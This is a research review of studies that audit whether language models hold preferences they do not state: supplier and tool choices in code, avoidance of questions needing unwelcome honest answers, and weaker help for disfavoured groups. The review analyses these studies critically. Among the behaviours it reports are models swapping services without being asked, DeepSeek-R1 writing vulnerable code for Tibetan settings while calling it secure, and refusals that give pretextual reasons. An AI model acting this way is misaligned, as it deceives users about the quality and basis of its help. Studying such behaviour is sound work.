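Zhang and colleagues also tried to prevent replacements through the prompt, using a smaller test set that included many prompts known to trigger them. Telling the model to use the service already in the code worked best. It reduced the replacement rate by about 20 percentage points on average, and for Llama from 25.3% to 3.3%. A general request to be fair and objective increased replacements, with GPT-4o's rate rising from 26.9% to 35.8%. A user who cares which service a program uses can therefore make a replacement less likely by naming the service in the prompt.

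The study is evidence for part 2, since the models made unrequested changes and favoured certain suppliers. It doesn't address part 1 because it doesn't measure what the models say about suppliers. The mismatch between replacements and new programs counts against part 3.

### Choosing between interchangeable tools

Agents also choose suppliers while they work, for instance when they need a weather forecast and several services on their list offer one. Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, assembled ten groups of five tools that do the same job and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times and rotated the list so that each tool came first once. Unlike Catal and colleagues, they compared the choices with an even split:

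bias = ½ × sum of |share of each tool − 1/number of tools|

If a model picks one of five tools 60% of the time and each of the others 10%, the bias is ½ × (0.4 + 4 × 0.1) = 0.4, so 40% of the choices would have to move to other tools to make the split even. A model that always picked the same tool would score 0.8.

The seven models scored between 0.25 and 0.37, and most favoured the same tools. A second score measured how much a model favoured a position in the list, and ranged from 0.17 for Qwen3 235B to 0.50 for DeepSeek V3.2. Models tended to rely on position when they had no strong favourite among the tools.

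The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely the tool's description matched the request, but this and six other features explained less than 40% of the variation. When the researchers swapped the descriptions of the most and least popular tools in each group, Gemini's choices changed considerably. After they trained a small model further on text about a single tool, that tool's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%.

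An even split is the right standard only if the tools are equivalent. *The Impact of Configuring Agentic AI Coding Tools on Build-vs-Buy Decisions* (2026), a plan for a study of how coding agents choose software libraries, rejects the even split because the options are rarely equally suitable. The study will instead record how often an agent picks the library it chooses most often, and whether that library is the same for two agents. Blankenstein and colleagues have a stronger case for the even split because they selected tools that can all answer the same requests. But a model that picks the tool with the clearest description may be choosing sensibly, and this still counts as bias in their score.

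The study's remedy is to have a small model remove the unsuitable tools and then pick at random from the rest. The filter almost never let through an unsuitable tool, but it wrongly removed about 11% of the suitable ones. Picking at random is fairer to suppliers, but users may prefer an agent that uses the same tool every time. The study meets part 2 of the test for tools that are truly interchangeable, but does not cover parts 1 and 3.

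### Defaults that give way to existing code

A model can have a strong default that existing code easily overrides. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent coding agents, two built on Claude models and two on OpenAI's. They used six choices in which both options work equally well, such as whether a program should return an ID as a number or as text. When the project contained no relevant examples, all four agents had the same default for each choice. When all the existing code did the opposite, the agents followed it in 359 of 360 trials.

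The location of that code mattered more than the amount. Three examples in files for the same part of the project led agents to adopt the other option in 96% of trials, while three examples in a neighbouring part did so in 4%. Written instructions also worked. In a test where all the existing code conflicted with what the user wanted, two of the agents succeeded in 59 of 60 trials with a written rule, in 38 of 60 with a code example, and in none without guidance.

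Choices of supplier also seem to depend on the project. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, Amplifying's follow-up audit of Anthropic's Claude Fable, reports that the model always chose Stripe for payments and GitHub Actions for automated building and testing. But in 13 of 20 categories, the top choice changed with the project's other technology. An auditor who tests only empty projects would overstate how rigid the defaults are. Most professional work takes place in existing projects, although the first choices in a new project can determine the work that follows.

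These defaults matter to suppliers and users, but nothing in the two audits suggests that the models hide them. A default counts as a suppressed preference only if the model denies it or declines to state it.

However, asking a model about its defaults does not reliably reveal them. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) examined eight models and found that the technologies they recommended in words poorly predicted the ones they used in code. A model that recommends one library and then uses another has misstated its preference, but this does not meet part 1 because the model neither refused to give a preference nor claimed to have none.

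To test for a preference among suppliers, an auditor could ask Gemini 2.5 Flash in a separate session whether it favours any company's services when the user does not name one. If it said it had no favourite, it would meet part 1. The auditor could then test part 3 outside programming, for example by having the model choose many times which of two suppliers should win a school's contract for office software. If it picked Google more often than the controls did, its bias towards Google in code would match a preference measured separately.

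### Trusting experts and algorithms

An agent may also have to choose whose judgement to rely on. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) compared models' stated preferences about this with their choices. The study tested eight models in mid-2024, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet.

In the first experiment, the models rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm, on a scale from 1 to 100, for 27 tasks such as diagnosing a disease or recommending a film. All eight models rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. In the second experiment, the models saw ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the correct answers. One was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The models then had to bet an imaginary $100 on which would make the better prediction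 next.

The human and the algorithm were the stronger predictor equally often, so a perfect judge would have bet on each half the time. When the task was to predict students' performance, the models bet on the algorithm 69.9% of the time. In 35 of the 48 combinations of model and task, the models were significantly more likely to identify the stronger predictor when it was the algorithm. The larger models made fewer mistakes. In a control experiment with two algorithms, the models as a group did not consistently favour either one, so the labels probably caused the bias towards the algorithm.

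This is one of the few studies that measure both stated and revealed preferences in the same models, but it meets only part of the three-part test. Part 1 fails because the models said they trusted humans more, so their preference is misstated rather than suppressed. The bets are good evidence for part 2, because the label changed the models' decisions when the track records should have settled them. Part 3 is missing because it requires separate evidence of a preference for algorithms, and the bets are the only measure of that preference.

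The models also gave their ratings without any information about performance, but had twenty predictions to evaluate when they placed bets. A model could trust experts in general and still be bad at counting correct answers, although that would not explain why its errors favoured the algorithm.

Bo and colleagues repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Five of the six had no significant gap in their average ratings, and all six rated the algorithm above the human more often than chance. The newer models were much better than the older ones at betting on the stronger predictor, and their remaining preference for algorithms when betting was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). They stated a preference for algorithms more often than their bets revealed one, the reverse of the earlier result.

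### Choosing which work to do

The most direct way to find out what work a model favours is to let it choose. In the study described earlier, Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they picked. In the first of three experiments, the model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, which was either tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, or creative, such as inventing metaphors. In the second, it chose between two Quora-style questions, and in the third, between professional tasks from different industries. To save money, the researchers cut off the professional work after 300 tokens, or roughly 200 words, but did not tell the models this before they chose.

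More capable models generally avoided the longer version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative, even when the output was the same length. On professional tasks, models tended to favour scientific and technical work and avoid real estate.

For the questions, Wang and colleagues used Elo scores to estimate the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The last column gives each score as the chance of choosing a question with that feature over an otherwise similar one without it.

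| Feature of the question | Score | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| A very helpful answer is possible | +204 | 76% |
| High risk that the answer causes harm | −120 | 33% |
| An honest answer would probably be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Explicit obscenity | −463 | 7% |

All 20 models avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy". They suggest that older models flattered users openly, and that training against flattery may have led newer ones to avoid situations that call for honesty instead. The avoidance is well supported, but the explanation is less certain. An unwelcome answer often concerns someone's relationship, health or character, and a model may avoid such questions because it has too little information about the person. The analysis includes features such as personal stakes and risk of harm, but it can't rule out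 every other factor that accompanies an unwelcome truth.

The labels add some uncertainty because each model labelled the questions itself, and the models agreed only moderately about which honest answers would be unwelcome. When the researchers used the majority's labels instead, the effects changed in size but not direction. All the questions were in English. There was also no human comparison group, and people might avoid the same questions.

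The study does not show that these preferences are suppressed, because nobody asked the models whether they avoid uncomfortable truths. The choice between two questions is also a direct test of preference, since the prompt is "Which question do you prefer to answer?"

People usually ask a model one question at a time, so it cannot pick a more pleasant one. The preferences that Wang and colleagues measured could serve as the separate measure for part 3. An auditor would then need to test whether a model gives vaguer or less complete answers to the questions it would rather avoid.

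## Testing whether help gets worse for disfavoured subjects

A model that cannot avoid a task it disfavours could still do it less well. To test for this, an auditor keeps the task the same and changes only whom it benefits or mentions. For example, the auditor might have a model write the same login page many times for a cycling club and many times for a gun club. The auditor then compares whether the model agrees to write the page and whether the code works (accuracy), protects members' passwords (security), and includes everything the prompt asked for (completeness). The gun club would notice a refusal immediately, but it might not discover that its passwords were badly stored until someone stole them.

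Changing the beneficiary is usually a cleaner test than changing the subject, because some subjects are harder than others. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), models judged the credibility of statements about different countries and people. Their F1 score for North Korea was 0.16 below average. But accuracy tended to be lower for any subject the models were unusually biased for or against, so a drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence of dislike.

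A model's refusals can suggest a different bias from its answers. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026), models judged whether to believe a person's report. They declined more often when the prompt described the person, but when they did answer, they trusted people described as Black slightly more. Refusals can also depend on the language of the prompt. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili. If those refusals came from a preference about the groups themselves, they would probably appear in both languages.

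### Preferences between 72 entities

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) measured preferences and behaviour in separate queries. The researchers, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested five frontier models on 72 entities that a person might donate to. They do not name the models or the entities.

Each model chose between the entities in all 2,556 pairs, five times per pair and in both orders, and the researchers converted the choices into Elo scores. Each model also ranked 36 of the entities in a single list. The two rankings agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. As a control, the models sorted the same 36 names alphabetically, which they did almost perfectly. The alphabetical order had almost no relation to their preferences, so the rankings were not an artefact of how models sort lists.

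The prompt's question, which entity has "the most positive impact on the world", is partly factual. A model could rank a malaria charity above an opera house because it has learned how many lives each one saves, without favouring the charity in any other sense.

### Donation advice and refusals

In the donation test, a user who has won $1,000 in a lottery asks which of two entities to give it to. The models' advice closely followed their measured preferences, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. When the user had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91.

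The wording probably raised these figures. In the prompt for the $1,000 donation, Slama and colleagues called the choice "a subjective decision", which they acknowledge may have invited the models to use their own preferences. In the prompt for the $100,000 donation, they told the models to give more to "more useful" entities. In any case, the two questions are nearly the same, since an adviser who thinks that an entity does the most good will naturally recommend donating to it. The result therefore shows that the models are consistent, but it doesn't show that a preference affects unrelated work.

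The main tests used prompts with wording that reduced refusals. To study the refusals themselves, the researchers removed this wording and repeated each question until the model answered, up to 100 times. All five models needed more attempts when a question involved entities they ranked lower, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83. These correlations compare totals for each entity. For a single pair, the two entities' scores explained only 5% to 31% of the variation in the number of attempts.

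The stated reasons for refusing also varied with rank. When Models C, D and E refused to choose between entities they ranked in the top quarter, they called the donation a personal decision in 96% to 99% of cases. For the bottom quarter, that share fell to between 51% and 61%, and appeals to neutrality rose from 1–2% to 27–30%. Model B appealed to neutrality in about nine refusals out of ten, whatever the entity, but it refused more often when it ranked the entities lower, so those entities received more of its neutral-sounding refusals.

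Controversy could also explain worse help with the entities a model ranks lowest. Those entities may be the most controversial, and developers train models to be careful with controversy. To separate this effect from preference, an auditor would need to test uncontroversial entities that the model ranks low, such as a badly run museum, and controversial ones that it ranks high.

### Reading accuracy and agent tasks

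The test of actual help used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. The user claims to be in a competition and promises to donate the $1,000 prize to one of the 72 entities. Neither the passage nor the question is related to the entity.

In the table, a positive correlation means better treatment of preferred entities: more recommendations, fewer refusals or higher accuracy. An asterisk marks results that missed the study's threshold for significance.

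| Model | Donation advice | Donation refusals | Reading accuracy | Reading refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15* | did not refuse |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | did not refuse |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24* | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10* | 0.23* |

The difference in accuracy is small despite the correlation of 0.64, which measures only how consistently accuracy rises with preference. Model C answered 88.9% of the questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5% for its most preferred. With 9,427 questions per entity, even a difference this small can be consistent. Slama and colleagues found an effect in two models, which they had decided in advance would count as weak evidence of a general pattern.

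Model D showed the opposite pattern. It refused more reading questions for entities it preferred, and was also significantly less accurate for them on a second set of 3,270 questions. These results do not fit a simple account in which models try harder for entities they like.

Some of the stated reasons for refusing were probably not the real ones. Every prompt described the same competition, yet Model C objected to cheating more often when the prize would go to an entity it ranked low. A user who read just one of these refusals would have no reason to suspect that the entity had affected the response.

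The researchers also tested longer work by giving the models tools and having them solve 53 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 16 hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark. They compared results for each model's five favourite entities with results for its five least favourite and found no significant difference for any model.

### What the null result can exclude

For these models and entities, the study rules out a large loss of accuracy on short reading questions. The results on the agent tasks are much less conclusive. Each model made 1,325 attempts per group of entities on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If the attempts are treated as independent, the researchers could reliably detect differences of at least about 5 percentage points on GAIA and 8 to 10 on Cybench. Effects the size of those on BoolQ would be too small to detect reliably.

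A yes-or-no answer also cannot capture the losses that users would find hardest to notice, such as a missing warning or a vague paragraph. The models did as little reasoning as their settings allowed, so the study does not show what they would do after thinking about the beneficiary. They may also have recognized the lottery and competition stories as tests. Slama and colleagues suggest that training to be helpful may outweigh weak preferences, which would explain the small effects, but they did not compare models with different amounts of this training.

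Because the models are anonymous, nobody outside the team can repeat the tests on them or check whether a model that refused to choose between two charities also claims to treat everyone alike.

Even so, Model B comes close to meeting all three parts of the test for leakage. Without the prompts that reduced refusals, it refused 96,614 times over 15,336 donation questions, or about six times per question, usually citing neutrality. It was also more accurate on reading tasks about entities it had ranked higher in separate queries, but the difference was less than one percentage point, which few users would notice. The evidence for part 1 is indirect, because the user asked for advice and not for the model's own preference.

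### Longer written work

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested tasks where quality can vary more. They had seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini, write essays, reports on technical failures and summaries of grant proposals, and translate Chinese passages into English. They told the models that if the text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving people of a given nationality or adopting a policy.

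The researchers had already ranked the outcomes for each model through repeated choices. They paired an outcome from the top third of a model's ranking with one from the bottom third, and had the model do the same writing task for each. Three judge models compared the two texts without seeing the outcome. The judges called more than half of the 8,400 pairs ties. In the rest, the text written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

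The judges could tell better work from worse. When the prompt stressed the importance of doing well, the text won 76.8% of the decided comparisons, and the improvement was significant in 25 of the 28 combinations of model and task. So the models could write better texts, but a preferred outcome did not lead them to. On this evidence, part 2 of the test fails for outcomes that a model merely ranks low.

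Clearly harmful causes had a different effect. Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, and compared the resulting texts with texts written from prompts that named no cause. The texts for harmful causes won only 40.5% of the time, and 29.9% for grant summaries. The researchers had removed refusals, so these were tasks the models had accepted but done less well. This is not leakage as defined here, since a harmful purpose is a reasonable ground for helping less. But a developer's training could have the same effect on causes that other people consider legitimate.

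### Less secure code for Tibet

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American cybersecurity company CrowdStrike, reports a much larger loss of quality. It tests DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the published model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not affect the results.

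The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and added one of 121 settings to the system prompt. The settings had no bearing on the code itself. In one, the model writes code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". The researchers sent each combination of task and setting five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts.

With no setting, 19% of R1's code was vulnerable. When the system prompt described an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of "almost 50%", which is a relative figure:

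- absolute rise: 27.2 − 19 = 8.2 percentage points
- relative rise: 8.2 ÷ 19 ≈ 43%

Almost three quarters of the replies in the Tibetan setting had no severe flaw, so the phrase does not mean that half the code was vulnerable.

In one example, R1 wrote secure code for processing PayPal payments when the prompt specified no setting. When asked to write it for a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code, handled customers' data insecurely and produced invalid PHP. It still described the result as a "secure foundation" that followed PayPal's best practices.

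R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, while Western models almost always complied. In some of these cases, R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike reports significantly less secure code for subjects including Falun Gong, the Uyghurs and Tibet.

### How much of the rise Tibet explains

The 19% baseline is the wrong comparison for the Tibetan control system because that setting adds both Tibet and an industrial control system to the prompt. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports figures that CrowdStrike had given the Washington Post two months earlier, including that 22.8% of the code was flawed for industrial control systems with no place named. If that figure comes from the same tests, Tibet accounts for 4.4 points of the 8.2-point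 increase over the baseline, and the control system accounts for the rest.

With 250 replies per setting, 4.4 points is a difference of 11 replies (68 against 57). A simple test that treats the replies as independent gives a p-value of about 0.26, so chance could easily produce such a gap. Detecting a gap of this size reliably would take about 1,500 replies per setting.

The number of settings adds to the doubt. Even if no setting had any effect, the highest rate among the 120 would be about 25% by chance. CrowdStrike reports that several settings differed significantly from the baseline, but does not say which statistical test it used or whether it corrected for so many comparisons. It also did not publish the rates for most settings. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) suspects that the company picked an especially bad case, and assumes that the unpublished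 results for Taiwan, Hong Kong and the rest of Tibet were milder.

An AI judge scored the code from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A human annotator checked 85 of its scores, and the judge identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of them. With a sample this small, its true accuracy could be from about 83% to 95%. Random mistakes by the judge would be more likely to hide a difference between settings than to create one. It would be a bigger problem if the judge scored code more harshly because a comment or a website's title contained the word "Tibet". CrowdStrike does not say whether it removed such clues.

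The company also sells security products, so it benefits commercially if customers worry about AI-written code. It published its method and the full list of details it used to build the settings, which helps others check the work, but the missing results matter more.

### Competing explanations

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the cause may be emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". If DeepSeek trained R1 to do so, the model may have learned negative associations with words such as "Uyghurs", which may then have affected its code. CrowdStrike presents this explanation as speculation and did not test it.

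Slashdot's *DeepSeek Writes Less-Secure Code For Groups China Disfavors*, which quotes the Washington Post's report at greater length, lists other possibilities, including deliberate sabotage on government orders and training data in which code from regions such as Tibet is rarer or of lower quality. CrowdStrike could have tested the training-data explanation by adding places such as Nepal or Bolivia, which are also far from the centres of the software industry but not sensitive in China, but the only country it used as a neutral comparison was the United States.

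The result for the Islamic State is also hard to explain by Chinese politics alone. R1 refused 61% of these requests, and 42.1% of the control-system code it wrote for the group was flawed, far more than for Tibet. Western models refuse to help the Islamic State too. The result resembles the weaker writing that Zhou and Ackerman found for harmful causes, so R1 may write worse code for any group it learned in training to treat as dangerous. If CrowdStrike left refusals out of the calculation, though, the 42.1% is based on only about 100 replies.

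The study is suggestive evidence for part 2 of the three-part test. It does not address part 1, because nobody asked R1 whether it serves all customers equally well. Other work partly supports part 3. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that R1's answers to 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China differed significantly from other models' answers, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified internal features linked to Chinese government positions. But the version of R1 hosted by Amazon did not give these unusual answers, so an auditor has to measure the preference and the code quality in the same deployment.

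### A failed replication

An independent attempt to repeat the result did not succeed. In a post on the forum LessWrong, gersonkroiz, in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, describes four approaches, developed with a colleague in a research training programme. They tested two of CrowdStrike's settings against a neutral one:

1. They gave R1 20 coding tasks, five times each, and had an AI judge score the code from 1 to 5.
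2. They replaced the scores with simple questions, such as whether the code was open to a particular kind of attack.
3. They tested whether R1 became worse at programming in general.
4. They used 282 prompts from CyberSecEval 4, a benchmark that checks code with fixed rules instead of an AI judge.

None of the approaches showed a noticeable difference. In the programming tests, R1 worked normally even for a company that promoted Falun Gong, and began to refuse only when the company was also described as affiliated with a "terrorist group".

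This weakens CrowdStrike's claim but does not refute it. With 100 replies per setting, the first approach would usually miss a rise of eight percentage points, and even 282 replies per setting could be too few to detect it. The judge also rated about 85% of the code vulnerable in the neutral setting, compared with 19% in CrowdStrike's study. A commenter who read the code agreed with the judge. gersonkroiz points out that neither researcher has a background in security and that CrowdStrike left out details that may matter. For example, CrowdStrike does not state which scores on its scale counted as vulnerable.

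### Political refusals in newer DeepSeek models

There appears to be no published test of whether newer DeepSeek models write worse code for these groups. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro's abilities and cost but did not test whether its work changes depending on who it is for.

Models clearly still refuse some political requests openly. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) had models write social media posts in support of various claims. Most of the benchmark concerns state propaganda, but two control experiments are relevant here. One used 50 uncontroversial facts, such as that France hosted the 2024 Olympics, and the other used 50 well-documented facts critical of China, such as the mass detention of Uyghurs. The table gives the share of replies that contained the claim at full strength.

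| Model | Uncontroversial facts (%) | Facts critical of China (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96 | 18 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96 | 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 88 | 24 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 77 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 98 | 90 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70 | 83 |

Part of the drop may be unrelated to China, because a massacre is a more delicate subject for a social media post than the Olympics. The share for GPT-5.6 Sol, a Western model, also fell by 18 points. Equally grave facts about other governments would have been a better control. Even so, the two DeepSeek models' drops of 78 and 55 points are far larger than any Western model's. GLM 5.2, which is also Chinese, did not show such a drop.

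The figures count a watered-down post as a failure to comply, so they are not pure refusal rates. For Kimi K3, the developer's own filter blocked 55 of the 200 prompts before the model could answer. Quelle and colleagues could not tell whether the model or a filter was responsible for the other models' failures.

These results are not evidence of leakage, but they make it more worthwhile to repeat the coding test on V4, because the political training that might have affected R1's code still seems to be in place.

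### Why the two main studies disagree

Slama and colleagues found a difference of less than one percentage point, while CrowdStrike found a difference of 8.2 points. The real gap between the two results is probably smaller, because CrowdStrike's figure falls to 4.4 points when the comparison is with other control systems, and some of that may be due to chance. Slama and colleagues also reported results for every model and chose their main analyses in advance, while CrowdStrike published results for a few of its 121 settings.

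The tasks also differ. A reading question has one right answer, so a model that knows it has little room to do worse. A small lapse in care is more likely to show up as a flaw in code, because a program can run perfectly and still store passwords insecurely. The agent tasks do not show whether this difference explains the gap, since an effect as large as CrowdStrike's could have gone unnoticed in the hacking puzzles.

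Who benefits may matter most. In the reading test, the entity would receive a donation from someone else, and even the lowest-ranked entities may be respectable organisations. In the coding test, a group that China's government bans or distrusts would often run the software itself. Zhou and Ackerman's results fit this explanation. A low rank alone seems to do little harm to a model's work, but training against a subject may do more. The claim about training is tentative, because the evidence for legitimate groups comes mainly from one company's tests of one model.

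A better experiment would have a model write the same programs for different groups, as CrowdStrike did, and apply all three parts of the test. It should include groups that the model ranks low but has not been trained to avoid, and places that are remote but not politically sensitive. The auditor could remove every mention of the group from the code, then use fixed rules to check it for flaws.

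## Deciding whether a measured tilt is a suppressed preference

Suppose a model rejects northern applicants more often than southern ones in a paired test, despite its own claim to treat applicants from every region alike. Before calling this a suppressed preference, the auditor has to consider what else could have caused the difference.

### Four explanations and their predictions

1. **Masking:** The training text linked northerners with bad traits, and post-training taught the model to deny any preference without removing the link. The base model, which is the version before post-training, should already show the tilt.
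2. **Unnoticed attribute:** The model has learned to be careful about region, but the resume mentions only a northern town, and the model does not register that region is at stake. The tilt should shrink when the prompt states the region openly.
3. **New tilt:** Post-training created the tilt, perhaps by overcorrecting for a prejudice against southerners. The base model should show little or no tilt.
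4. **No preference:** The northern resume always came second, or the training text mentions northern towns mostly in stories about factory closures. The tilt should disappear when the auditor changes the order or wording, or should not appear in unrelated tasks.

Masking and a new tilt can both produce a suppressed preference, because the definition depends on what a model says and does, not on how it learned this. An unnoticed attribute is a borderline case, since the model's claim to be fair may be accurate whenever it recognizes the attribute. The explanations can also combine. For example, post-training might strengthen an existing link.

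### Associations behind a refusal

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* offers some support for masking. The researchers compared the internal activity of different models and found a pattern, called a feature, tied to Chinese government positions in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The model normally refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. It produced propaganda when the researchers strengthened the feature and a more truthful answer when they weakened it. Adjusting the feature had almost no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which had its own feature for American exceptionalism.

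The refusal therefore hid content that the model could produce. But the same feature influenced both the refusal and the slant, whereas masking implies that post-training put a refusal on top of an older association. The researchers do not say whether the feature came from deliberate training or from the training text. They also did not test whether it affects ordinary work, so the study gives some evidence for part 1 of the three-part test but none for part 2. A useful next step would be to weaken the feature in a DeepSeek model and check whether any difference in the security of the code it writes for Tibet also shrinks.

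Masking is also plausible for demographic groups. Himelstein and colleagues found that making models refuse less often barely changed their scores on a standard bias test, which suggests that the method did not cause the skewed choices the researchers uncovered. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise in models' responses to prompts that described people from different groups. Post-training generally raised the scores but left the groups in much the same order.

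### When a model does not register race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, tested whether post-trained models overlook race. They gave 9,232 prompts about racial stereotypes to the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B. In the explicit prompts, the model rated how far it agreed with statements such as "black is related to revolver". In the implicit prompts, it matched "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". A fair model would reject nearly all the explicit statements and match "black" with the negative word about half the time.

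Post-training reduced agreement with the explicit stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised the share of stereotyped matches from 64.1% to 91.4%. When the prompt made clear that the words were colours, the share was similar, at 93.6%. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colour words, the share fell to 38.5%. The post-trained model therefore seems to have treated "black" and "white" as colours unless the prompt indicated race. With names, it matched the Black person with the negative word less than half the time, which looks more like overcorrection.

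In the smaller Llama 3 8B, the researchers then copied the model's internal representation of "black" or "white" from a matching prompt into a new prompt, which asked whether a missing word referred to race or colour. In the post-trained model, this pushed the answer towards colour as strongly as copying a representation from a prompt about colours did. In the base model, it didn't push the answer much in either direction.

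To test whether this caused the bias, Sun and colleagues made the post-trained 8B model more aware of race. Inserting a representation taken from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced stereotyped matches from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms reduced them to 42.4%. Changes to the model's early layers, which process the words first, worked better than changes to later layers.

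These experiments make the explanation credible, but they have three weaknesses. First, one of the training examples describes bias in companies, so the model may have learned to watch for discrimination as well as to recognise what the words mean. Second, the 8B model also agreed with 61.1% of the explicit stereotypes, so it lacks the contrast between fair statements and biased associations that the researchers set out to explain. Third, a model that reads "black" as a colour and links it with guilt is not expressing a preference about people, though Sun and colleagues count the link as bias because a reader could reasonably take it as racial. The 70B model meets part 1 of the test, but matching words is not ordinary work, so the study does not address part 2.

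A model is more likely to miss an attribute when the cue is subtle. Vedula and colleagues found that open-weight models made far more errors when details such as wrinkles replaced an explicit mention of age. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) similarly describes models that showed little open prejudice when the prompt mentioned race, but substantial bias when only the use of African American English indicated it. A model is less likely to miss race when names on resumes indicate it, since Sun and colleagues found that names made the model treat the question as one about race.

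### Comparing models before and after post-training

Hiring bias changed direction between GPT-3.5-turbo and later models, which fits the idea that post-training overcorrected. However, Gao and colleagues found a correlation with release date, and developers also changed the training text and model size between releases. To test the effect of post-training, researchers need to compare a base model with its own post-trained version.

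Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, did this for ten pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families. The models chose between two candidates for jobs in 177 occupations. Each resume stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status. The researchers report that post-training increased the advantage for women by 396% and for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. The table converts their results into changes in a candidate's odds of being chosen over an otherwise identical candidate.

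| Characteristic | Base models | Post-trained models | Weight after ÷ weight before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | +2.6% | +13.5% | 5.0 |
| Black | +1.9% | +10.0% | 5.1 |
| Disabled | −3.4% | −8.4% | 2.5 |
| Qualifications | – | – | 3.4 to 4.5 |

The last row matters because qualifications had almost no effect on the base models' choices, which were therefore close to random. Post-training made the models more decisive, which would increase the weight of every factor that already had a slight influence. Relative to qualifications, the weights of gender and race grew by about 10% to 50%, and the weight of disability fell. The tilts also had the same direction before and after post-training. These results fit the strengthening of an existing tilt better than the creation of a new one.

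The hiring results also count against the explanation that the models did not notice the attribute, because the resumes stated each candidate's gender and all 20 post-trained models in the wider study still favoured women. Wang, Shen and Thaler provide strong evidence for part 2 of the test, but did not ask the models whether they favour any group.

*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten pairs of models from ten developers and found a much less consistent effect for race. The models again chose between two applicants, but saw them in both orders, with names as the cue for race and gender. On average, post-training raised the callback rate of Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points. Two models accounted for nearly all of the change for race. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, post-training reduced a gap of 7.1 points against Black applicants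 to 0.2, which corrected the bias without overcorrecting it.

Age is the clearest candidate for a new tilt in this study. Post-training lowered the callback rate of applicants over 45 relative to those under 35 by an average of 3.6 points, and the relative rate fell in eight of the ten models. IBM's Granite 4 went from no gap to a 10-point gap against older applicants. The base models did respond to qualifications here, though less than the post-trained ones, so random choices by the base models are a less likely reason for the difference.

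Overcorrection does not explain the age result, because training against discrimination should have protected older applicants. In the Olmo models, the age bias grew during supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. That stage also improved the models' judgement of qualifications more than any other stage did. An older applicant in this test had the same record as a younger one but had graduated earlier, so a model might have concluded that the older applicant had taken longer to achieve the same things. Bone and colleagues provide evidence for part 2 but none for parts 1 and 3.

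*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) followed one model, OLMo 3 7B, through three stages of post-training. The model wrote stories about workers in 15 occupations from prompts that didn't specify the workers' gender. Compared with the base model, the odds that the worker was a woman were 2.3 times as high after the first stage, 2.8 times after the second and 3.1 times after the third. If the base model had made half the workers women, the final model would have made about 76% of them women. But the base model's stereotypes about which jobs women do remained, and the base model already overrepresented women relative to US labour statistics in nearly all the occupations checked.

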